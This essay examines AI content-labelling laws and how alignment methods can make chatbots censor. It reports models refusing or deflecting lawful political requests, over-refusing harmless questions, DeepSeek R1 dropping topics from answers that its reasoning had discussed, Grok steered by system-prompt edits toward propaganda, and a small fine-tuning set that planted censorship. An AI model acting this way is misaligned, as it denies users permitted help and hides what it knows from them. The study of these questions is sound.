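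A correct flag can still lead to an unfair accusation. Masnick (2026), writing in Techdirt about watermark mandates, objects that a label showing only that somebody used AI treats misuse the same as legitimate help, such as help for non-native English speakers and some disabled people. An essay that a student wrote and a model corrected for grammar might carry the same mark as one the model wrote entirely.

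### What missing credentials prove

A photograph may lack credentials because the camera doesn't support them, somebody took a screenshot, a social network removed them or the photographer deleted them for safety. C2PA says that its standard does not protect against the complete removal of manifests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a manifest as evidence of provenance when it is present, but draws no conclusion when it is absent. Google Messages follows this principle by displaying a file's recorded history if there is one, without judging whether the file is real (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). A missing AI watermark doesn't prove that a person made something either, since many generators don't add one.

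A missing credential can be weak evidence that a picture is fake, and its weight depends on how common credentials are. Suppose a picture is as likely to be fake as real, and that 99% of fakes and 95% of real photographs lack credentials. A missing credential then raises the probability that the picture is fake from 50% to only 51%. If most cameras adopted the standard and only 20% of real photographs lacked credentials, the probability would rise to 83%.

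Wider adoption would therefore make it more reasonable, on average, to suspect pictures without credentials, but that suspicion would also do more harm to people whose real pictures have none. Many of these people would have old phones or good reasons to hide. Young and colleagues expect the public to grow more sceptical of such material and warn that this could discredit people who record atrocities. If the nurse deleted her manifest to protect herself, her photograph would become less believable.

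A court that required provenance credentials could exclude a truthful witness's photo because an old phone couldn't attach them or because the certificate had expired. It could also admit a fake with valid credentials. Judges can avoid these errors by treating credentials as one piece of evidence and asking who took the picture and what other recordings show.

Schools have less time and fewer safeguards. A school can apply for access to Anthropic's watermark detector, but a student accused based on its result might be unable to repeat the test. Drafts and a conversation about the essay would be fairer evidence, though they take teachers more time.

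Platforms make these decisions automatically, so one bad rule affects millions of posts. A network that hid every picture without credentials would hide most real photographs along with the fakes. Jia and colleagues argue that actions with more serious consequences should require stronger evidence. A detector's score may justify asking a moderator to look at a post, but not publicly accusing the person who posted it.

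## When do labelling laws become a means of surveillance or censorship?

A social network that hides pictures without credentials can drop the rule when users complain, but a labelling law is harder to escape because it binds every company in its market. The EU, China, India and California now require AI companies to mark what their models produce. None of these laws requires the mark to include a person's name, or requires platforms to remove content merely because it has no mark.

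A labelling law could still become a means of control through three changes, which can happen in any order: the law requires labels to identify the creator, platforms demote or block unlabelled content, and officials decide what counts as false and use the labels to find whoever made it. So far, there is more evidence of officials using their powers over content than of laws requiring names or platforms hiding unlabelled posts.

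### The four laws

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, explains how companies can comply. The Code was published on 10 June 2026. A European Commission page of the same name describes it as voluntary, but a company that signs it can more easily show that it obeys the law.

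The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that might mislead people and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check for labels. Large companies such as DeepSeek and Douyin responded with watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools, according to Caixin Global (2025).

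India amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026. Bar and Bench reports that services for making or spreading AI content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The rules exempt routine good-faith editing, translation and similar work.

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) covers images, video and audio, but not text. A 2025 amendment adds duties for large platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders from January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes a further amendment, SB 1000, which rewrote the rules for AI providers with immediate effect on 30 September 2026.

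| | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the mark record? | That AI made or altered the content | AI status, the company's name or code, a content number | A unique identifier for the computer system used | Company, system, version, time, a unique identifier |
| Can it lead to a person? | Only if a company adds more, or has kept other records | Yes, through company records and real-name accounts | Yes, through the platform's account records | Yes, if the company's records link the identifier to a user |
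| Who can read it? | The public, though companies may limit text detectors to experts | Anyone who opens the file's metadata | Depends on the method the platform chooses | Anyone, with a free tool |
| What happens to unmarked content? | Platforms have no duty to act under Article 50 | Platforms must label it if the user declares it or they suspect AI | Large platforms must ask the user, check the answer and label AI content | Large platforms must show whether provenance data exists |
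| What are the penalties? | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Those in other Chinese laws | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' posts | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

The penalties mostly fall on companies, which gives them a reason to mark too much rather than too little. In California, a provider that breaks the law for 30 days owes at least $150,000. China's measures also forbid individuals to maliciously delete, alter or fake labels.

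### From a content number to a name

China's mandatory technical standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, gives the hidden label seven fields, none of which holds the user's name. One field uses 1, 2 or 3 to show whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Two name the company that generated the content and the service that spread it, and two more hold the unique number each of them gives the content. The last two are reserved for security data.

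The numbers can still lead to one. China's earlier rules on synthetic media, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), came into force in January 2023 and give the police a share in supervising these services. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or identity card number, and to refuse publishing services to anyone unverified. An investigator with a suspicious video could therefore:

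1. read the generating company's code and the content number in the metadata,
2. ask the company which account received the content with that number, and
3. ask for the verified identity behind the account.

This works if the company has recorded which account received which number. The platform's number can also lead to the account that posted the video. In a country without real-name registration, the same label might lead only to a throwaway email address. Whether China's label exposes anyone therefore depends mainly on the identity checks, which are not part of the labelling measures.

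Tracing was an official purpose of the labels from the start, so using them for it is not function creep. In its announcement, reposted by zgm.cn, the regulator says that labels both alert users and support supervision and tracing. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports one such use, in a cross-border investigation into AI-generated fake news. A research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University said that the time needed to trace responsibility in that investigation fell from an average of 72 hours to 12.

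The Xinhua article is the clearest evidence that anyone has used a labelling law to trace people or companies, but it is limited. Xinhua is a state news agency, and the figure comes from a single investigation. The article doesn't say what the fake news was or whom the investigators found, so they may have caught a fraudster or a critic.

Xinhua also reports that major AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months, while leading social media platforms put visible notices on more than 220 million. The two figures count different things, but the ratio of nearly 700 to one suggests that most labelled content is private, such as chatbot answers that nobody posts.

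Article 9 of China's labelling measures allows a provider to leave the visible label off a picture if the user requests it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep "relevant logs" for at least six months. The English translation does not specify what the logs must contain, but they would be of little use unless they showed who received the unlabelled file.

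India's identifier points to a computer system, not a person. Grant Thornton's *What will it take to build India's next global IP?* describes it as traceable to the platform or service, which would then have to look up the user's account. Even before the 2026 amendments, India's IT Rules required platforms to help authorised agencies verify identities. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* lists the possible disclosure of users' identities among the concerns about the new rules. LawStreet reports that services are also barred from letting anyone remove or alter the metadata. An Indian nurse who used AI to blur a colleague's face might therefore be unable to delete the metadata, though she could delete an ordinary manifest.

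### Does the EU Code keep names out?

In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues advise companies to include useful details, such as the name of the AI system and the time, "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". This advice is optional, because the sentence about sensitive information begins with "encouraged", and the Code uses "will" for what signatories must do. If such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, it must comply with EU data protection law, and the Code recommends storing it separately from the AI label.

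The advice also covers only metadata. The Code requires an invisible watermark on everything except very short text (currently under 200 tokens), but it gives no similar advice about what a watermark may contain. A company that put user numbers in its watermarks would have to justify them under data protection law, but the Code does not forbid it. Anthropic chose to leave user numbers out, though the Code did not require this.

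The rules on logging are stricter. A company may keep copies or fingerprints of its model's output to help with detection, but this is optional and cannot replace marking. A company that keeps such logs must record only the output, protect journalists' sources, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. Under the Code, none of this creates a general commitment to keep prompts. If the nurse's AI provider followed these rules, it might hold a copy of her letter for a short time, but not her original notes. However, the rules apply only to logs kept for detection, not to chats that a provider stores for other reasons.

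Article 50(4) puts milder pressure on writers to identify themselves. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can easily show that it meets these conditions. An anonymous professional blogger may edit just as carefully, but may have to reveal who they are to prove it to a regulator. Otherwise, they have to accept a label that will make some readers distrust the text.

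### Personal data in California's rules

California's law takes the opposite approach to China's real-name rule. Under SB 1000, AI providers may not require people to give personal information to use their systems, except where strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Their checking tools may not display personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly consented.

The second of these protections replaced a weaker one. The 2025 amendment excluded anything inside a digital signature from its definition of "personal provenance data", yet it defined a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the content. A name in a certificate could therefore have been left unprotected.

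Platforms' duties will also end some of the accidental protection people get when social networks discard manifests. From January 2027, large platforms in California may not knowingly strip digital signatures, or provenance data that describes a device or system, if keeping them is technically feasible. Platforms may still remove data that could identify a particular user, but the law has no such exception for signatures, so strangers could still link pictures that share a certificate.

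The rules for cameras and phones are more carefully written. From 2028, new models must by default embed the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time, but they must let users choose whether to include these details. The law does not require a location or a serial number.

SB 1000 does add one sensitive field, which would state whether the AI system was designed mainly as assistive technology. Some people with motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy speak through AI voice tools, and Disability Rights California warned legislators that labelling their speech as synthetic could reveal their disability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), explains that the bill's author chose this field over a full exemption for fear that dishonest companies would exploit one.

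The final law exempts such systems until 1 January 2029. After that, the label must state the fact that the group wanted to keep private, and state it more explicitly than before. Legislators were trying to stop a label from misdescribing disabled people, not to expose them. A required field can therefore come to hold sensitive information even when nobody intends surveillance.

### Who can read the marks?

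The EU Code requires signatories to offer a free detector. Small providers may charge heavy users, but regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups all get the same free, unlimited access. Because watermarks in plain text are unreliable, companies may for now restrict the detectors for them to verified experts from those groups. Police could then test a nurse's letter even though the nurse herself might not be able to.

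The police can learn little about a person from a detector that reports only whether a company's AI made something. The greater risk is that the provider could use the submitted text to search its stored chats, which the Code forbids in most cases. The provider may use the submitted content only to detect marks, with narrow exceptions such as security, and must delete it immediately afterwards under a "zero retention" policy. It may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse.

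These limits protect people who check content, including a reader who wants to know whether a leaflet was AI-generated. They don't protect the nurse if the police send her letter to the provider with a court order, because the police are then demanding records, not using the detector. The Code's privacy rules apply "without prejudice to applicable EU law", so a lawful order takes precedence.

China's measures contain no comparable limits on what a company may do with label data. Under Article 12, companies must instead strengthen their sharing of label information to combat illegal activity. In the EU, deployers need not disclose a deepfake if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, so an undercover officer may use a synthetic face without a label.

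### Do platforms have to hide unlabelled content?

China's labelling measures come closest to penalising content that lacks a mark. If a platform detects traces of AI in a file that has no hidden label, and the user has not declared it as AI-generated, the platform must add a notice that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. It must also record the suspicion in the metadata, which travels with the file. The measures do not order the platform to block or demote the post, and they give the user no way to appeal. A platform that mistook a real video of a flood or a protest for AI-generated content would attach an official-looking warning to it.

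India's rules require large platforms to ask users before publication whether their content is synthetic, and to check the answer with automated tools. Grant Thornton notes that a platform that fails to do this could lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post. The rules call for labelling, but a platform that can't tell whether a post is synthetic may find it safer to reject it.

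From 2027, large platforms in California must show users whether provenance data is available. If the nurse had deleted her photograph's manifest, the photograph could appear with a notice that no record exists. The sponsor of SB 1000 acknowledged a similar danger with visible AI labels, which can imply that everything without a label is authentic and everything with one is suspect. The bill therefore dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise supported the bill, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for people to learn where content came from.

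There is no good evidence yet that any platform has demoted or blocked lawful content because it lacked a mark required by a labelling law. But platforms rarely publish their ranking rules, so users whose posts were demoted might notice only that fewer people were viewing them.

### When officials decide what is false

Someone can accurately label a video as AI-made without deciding whether it is misleading. Bontcheva and colleagues write that EU disclosure is meant to inform people about a deepfake's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Censorship becomes more likely when the same law or ministry connects labels to a power to remove false or unlawful content.

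India's amendments that introduced AI labels also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after an order from 36 hours to three, and give them only two hours to act on complaints about sexual images or impersonation. The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, including posts unrelated to AI. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026) lists AI detection tools and Sahyog, a central portal for removal notices, as parts of the same government effort.

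Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) explains that Section 69A of India's IT Act permits blocking orders on specified grounds. Section 79 lets officials notify a platform that a post is unlawful, and the platform risks losing its safe harbour from liability for users' posts if it leaves the post up. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre runs Sahyog, a portal for sending these notices. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that officials have used Section 79 to make Meta and X take down posts with little transparency or legal recourse.

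A platform can have a financial reason to comply with a doubtful notice. It is better off removing a post whenever the probability that the post is unlawful, multiplied by the loss if it is, exceeds what the platform earns by leaving it up. If the post earns 10 rupees and the possible loss is 1 million rupees, the platform is better off removing it even if the chance that it is unlawful is just over one in 100,000. More time would help only if the platform used it to establish that the post was lawful, which it can rarely do in three hours.

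Two events suggest that the problem is real. According to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), a High Court held in October 2026 that telling users about takedown orders against their posts is essential to natural justice, although the rules do not require it. On 25 November an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, petitioned the Delhi High Court to strike down a central part of the government's automated blocking mandate. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) says the mandate has led to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms. The petition calls Meta's systems "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression".

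The petition contains allegations by a party with an interest in the outcome, and the court has not yet ruled on it. It concerns automated blocking, so it would be evidence against the labelling duty only if missing or incorrect labels had triggered some of the removals. The Indian evidence therefore shows officials and automated systems removing political speech in a country that has just made AI content easier to trace, but it does not show that the labels caused any removal.

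California also tried to regulate false content directly. In 2024 it passed one law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and another banning people from distributing some of it. The Assembly committee reports that legal proceedings blocked both laws. Those cases did not involve the state's labelling law, which still applies. California's legislators were as willing as India's government to restrict political deepfakes, but the courts stopped them.

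### Are compulsory labels worth the risk?

The case for compulsory labels begins with people whom voluntary labelling failed to protect. The Assembly committee describes deepfake nude images of 16 pupils that circulated at a California middle school in 2024, and a company that lost $25.6 million after a video call in which everyone except the victim was fake. Viewers and victims bear most of this harm, so AI companies have little reason to pay for marking voluntarily. If only some companies mark their output, anyone who wants an unmarked fake can use another company's tool.

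Defenders can also argue that a fixed legal duty is safer than informal pressure. A published law can ban unnecessary data collection, as California's does, and citizens can challenge it in court. Indian officials defend the short deadlines by saying that 36 hours was too long once a fake had gone viral. This argument is strong for intimate images, where each hour adds to the harm and a moderator can usually recognise the problem quickly, but much weaker for political satire, where deciding whether a post is unlawful takes time and a wrongful removal during an election cannot be put right afterwards.

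Free-speech advocates in India worry that platforms acting in haste will remove satire and political commentary, according to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026). In concessions, the government dropped a draft rule that labels cover 10% of the visible area and now requires notices to give reasons. But the rules don't require anyone to pass those reasons on to users.

WITNESS fears laws that would make journalists register before their work can carry verified credentials, but none of the four regimes has such a law. California's limits on personal data and the EU's rules on logging address part of this concern, but neither restricts what a future law on journalism could require. China's government would not need such a law, because real-name accounts already identify people who publish through mainstream services.

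Compulsory labels may also burden honest users more than dishonest ones. Xinhua's reporters found AI-label removal sold openly, with basic tools costing as little as 9.9 yuan (about $1.40). A fraudster can afford that, while a law-abiding critic who leaves the label in place stays traceable. Defenders can reply that many people who post misleading videos are careless and won't pay to remove a label. Xinhua gives the example of a guesthouse owner whose AI-generated video of a new Maybach led old friends to call and ask him for loans. A visible label would have prevented the misunderstanding without including a number that could be traced to him.

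## Can the methods that stop AI models doing harm also make them censor?

Labelling laws apply to content that already exists, but developers can also stop a model from producing certain content at all. Suppose the nurse asks an AI model to help her organise a petition about the hospital kitchen, and the model declines. Developers train models to refuse requests so that people cannot get instructions for bombs, and the same training can make models refuse to help with a petition.

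Methods that stop AI models doing harm can also make them censor, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026) in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, but its methods don't determine whose values those are. Ball and Hackemann therefore call the methods dual-use, and say that governments and companies already use them for censorship and manipulation.

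### Three stages of control

A developer first trains a model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Filters remove documents from the collection, usually those containing personal data, pornography or junk, by blocking whole websites, counting forbidden words or using another model to judge each page. The same filters could remove documents about a historical event, and the finished model could not describe that event unless somebody supplied the facts later.

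The developer then trains the model to behave as an assistant. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Other methods use written principles instead of human judges. A censor could pick judges who share the government's views or, more easily, rewrite the principles.

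The last stage is run time, when people are using the model. A system prompt is hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and separate filters can check the request or the answer. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Ball and Hackemann compare the three stages as follows.

| | Filtering training data | Training after pre-training | Run-time filters and instructions |
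|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training process | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Skill needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The controls that are easiest to add to a model are also the most superficial, but they may be enough for a censor if people can use the model only through its official service.

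Training after pre-training can take fewer resources than the table suggests. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small open model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. It also began to censor Chinese topics that the 30 examples had not mentioned.

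### What counts as misuse?

Every aligned model withholds something, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell censorship from legitimate refusal. They count a use of alignment methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

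This definition works well for clear cases. A model may refuse to explain how to make a bomb, because human rights law allows limits that protect other people. Refusing to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 counts as censorship, whatever Chinese law requires. The part about private interests is less precise. It would cover a company that quietly stops its chatbot from recommending a rival's products, though few people would call that censorship.

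*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so Russian text on the web over-represents the official view. Their filter may improve access to information by correcting for another country's censorship, but it also gives them the power to decide what counts as propaganda. The definition does not settle whether this filter is censorship. It helps that the developers describe it openly, because users can then take it into account.

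Naseh and colleagues instead compare models from different companies. They call a refusal "global" censorship if other companies' models refuse too, and "local" if only one model does. Researchers can apply this test without debating human rights, and it exposed a flaw in an existing set of 1,156 prompts meant to measure censorship of sensitive Chinese subjects. An OpenAI model also refused about 83% of the prompts, and many of them asked for something harmful. However, agreement between companies does not make a refusal legitimate. If governments forced every developer to suppress the same subject, those refusals would count as ordinary safety under this test. The test is a good way to find suspicious refusals, but judging them still requires a view about rights.

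### China's register of chatbots

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before the public can use it. To get onto this government registry, a public chatbot therefore has to show that it censors.

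The process works roughly as follows:

1. The company filters its training data and prepares a list of forbidden keywords and several banks of test questions.
2. It tests whether the model answers safely and refuses what it should refuse.
3. It files through the local office of the CAC.
4. Once the service is live, it displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* says that a company must file any model it develops, fine-tunes or hosts itself. An app that only uses a filed model needs a simpler registration. Local offices handle these registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 30 June 2026 the CAC had counted 988 filed services and 598 registered apps or functions, up from 796 and 481 four months earlier.

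Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the CAC requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers. Companies must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set basic safety requirements since November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a company must have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. When tested on 300 of them, the model must refuse at least 285 (95%). The company must also have 500 legitimate questions, and the model may refuse at most 15 (5%) of a sample of 300.

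The second limit shows that the regulator does not want chatbots to avoid every difficult subject, but the limit may not protect political criticism. If a tenth of the legitimate questions criticise a policy, a model could refuse 40% of those, answer everything else and still pass, because it would have refused only 4% overall.

The CAC also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu describe audits by specialised teams and a campaign from April to July 2025, after which the CAC reported that companies had become better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says that the CAC may take down services that have not filed, and that app stores must check compliance before they list an app. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* says that rules in force since July 2026 place additional content limits on chatbots that imitate human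 companions. It is uncertain how strictly companies follow the standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubted in December 2025 that developers rushing to release new models would follow them all.

China's content labels help officials find a post after someone publishes it. Under the registry, the company has to screen content before publication, so no official has to read the nurse's petition.

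### Do Chinese models refuse more?

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

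The gap between the two groups of models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so it does not come only from weaker technology or different customers. Models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, as they would if the training text were responsible, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the groups. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the view that regulation causes the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its lower rate, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved a cause.

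A model that often refuses may simply be cautious. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the country in each request. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in matching versions set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They also added 12 non-political requests. The table shows how often the models refused the political requests in English.

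| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

In response to one request, the Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition when the cities were Canadian, but pointed the user to official channels when they were Chinese. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the task was the same. But the US models were also more reluctant about China, so Chinese regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

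The Chinese models in the experiment also refused requests to organise other people more often than requests to express an opinion. The refusal rate rose from 41.7% for opinions to 65.7% for organising when the request was anti-government, and from 23.6% to 53.7% when it was pro-government. Earlier research had found the same priority among China's social media censors, who tolerate some criticism but suppress collective action. If the nurse lived in China, the models would therefore be more likely to refuse to help with her petition than with a complaint in her own name.

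The models still refused many harmless opinions, even though most could recognise them. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time.

When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the difference in refusals between China and a foreign country fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23% of the political answers deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A count of outright refusals would not include these answers.

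### In the model or in the service?

The difference between training and a run-time filter matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. A person who does this avoids the company's filter, but the effects of training remain in the weights.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 finance questions through the service of its developer, Moonshot, but answered the same 20 through another company's. The refusals therefore came from Moonshot's service, not the model's weights. Such filters can be crude. Three DeepSeek models refused five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found blocking that looked more deliberate, with Moonshot's service rejecting 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before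 Kimi K3 could answer them.

Naseh and colleagues found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek R1, which people can run privately. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and other models did not. Because they selected only censored prompts, the total does not show how often R1 censors. For a fairer measure, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics. When they translated the original prompts, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. About 97% of the censored English answers were stock statements that praised China without answering the question, rather than refusals.

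R1 also shows its reasoning before it answers, which gave researchers another way to look for censorship. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Chinese about 646 topics that the authorities had censored and 20 that were not sensitive. R1 gave no answer on 12 of the censored topics. On another 72, it discussed the topic in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer, which contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with the 20 non-sensitive topics.

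*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that nobody outside a company can draw these distinctions for a closed model. If the model refuses a request, the user cannot tell whether its training or a recently added filter caused the refusal.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models it does not regulate, because developers train them on web text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training data for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

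To test how state-controlled news in training data affects a model's answers, researchers gave an open model from Meta extra pre-training on different sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. The original model said that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it said that China was a democracy.

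To look for the same pattern in commercial models, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for other questions. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

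Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have another explanation, and they do not know how well their experiment imitates commercial training. They think the influence has so far been unintentional, so it does not fit easily into Ball and Hackemann's account of deliberate misuse. The influence may be strongest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

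Developers can counter this by filtering out state media, as TildeOpen does. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not be enough. The filter would have to recognise state media's wording wherever it appears, and a censor could use that filter to remove dissent.

### Grok and its owner

A company's owner can influence a model's politics without any government order. Ball and Hackemann's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and gender, and Grok's tone soon changed. In 2025 Grok also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann say that this was deliberate and served Musk's political agenda. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's response software had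 steered it towards a particular political topic, but the company called the change unauthorised. Somebody therefore altered Grok's political answers, though it is less clear who ordered this change.

The changes apparently came from new wording in the system prompt. This method requires only a few sentences and access to the service, whereas China's requires thousands of test questions and a regulator. Its effects are also hard to control. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" contributed to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. People noticed because the answers were extreme and many were public. If an owner made a chatbot slightly less critical of one politician, the change might go unnoticed for much longer.

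### Three objections

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments don't need alignment methods to censor AI, since they can ban a model. China already keeps out Western ones. But a ban deprives a country of the model's other uses, whereas an aligned model can still write code and teach chemistry while avoiding politics. A ban is also visible to everyone. Liu and colleagues point out that only the user sees a model's refusal, whereas outsiders can find and count deleted posts. Finally, a ban applies only in the country that imposes it, while censorship in a model's weights is present in every copy, wherever it is used.

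Another objection is that constitutions and independent courts protect people in democracies. In the EU, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act also restrict manipulation and require companies to report on their systems. This is a good answer to fears of direct government censorship, as long as the courts remain independent, but a weaker answer to the Grok case. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from dictating a chatbot's opinions, but it might protect an owner who does so.

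A more radical critic would accept the whole argument and conclude that alignment research should stop. Adults can write a dangerous pamphlet in a word processor without anyone asking Microsoft to inspect it. On this view, ways of getting past a model's refusals help safeguard freedom, as does software for getting around internet blocks. Ball and Hackemann reply that poorly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides, that criminals could use unrestricted models, and that the dangers will grow as AI acts more independently.

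Stopping the research would also do little to prevent censorship, because today's methods already work well enough for censors and need few enough resources. But future research might help censors make their filters more precise. The models that Liu and colleagues tested refused so much harmless speech that users could easily notice. A filter that blocked only petitions and protests would annoy fewer people and attract less attention.

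### Would the proposed remedies work?

Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their training data and alignment policies, at least to independent auditors. An auditor with this access could see a filter that outside tests can't distinguish from the model. The auditor must be independent because the CAC also audits models, to check that their censorship works.

If a company will not cooperate, researchers can test its model repeatedly from outside. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused 30.9% of sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. The same tests showed that a clumsy OpenAI safety filter flagged a good deal of historical and educational material as violence. A refusal is not proof of censorship, however, because some "refusals" are replies that the model has no information about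 the person in question, as *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes.

Standard benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions, would make results easier to compare. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A benchmark like this can catch Chinese censorship but doesn't test for pressure from Washington. The Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, also has an interest in the outcome. In a NIST statement, the commerce secretary said an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek showed that "American AI dominates". Ball and Hackemann rightly ask for benchmarks that cover many countries. A good benchmark also needs harmless political questions for comparison. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the prompts critical of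 China and 70% of the harmless ones, so its refusals reflect general caution about politics.

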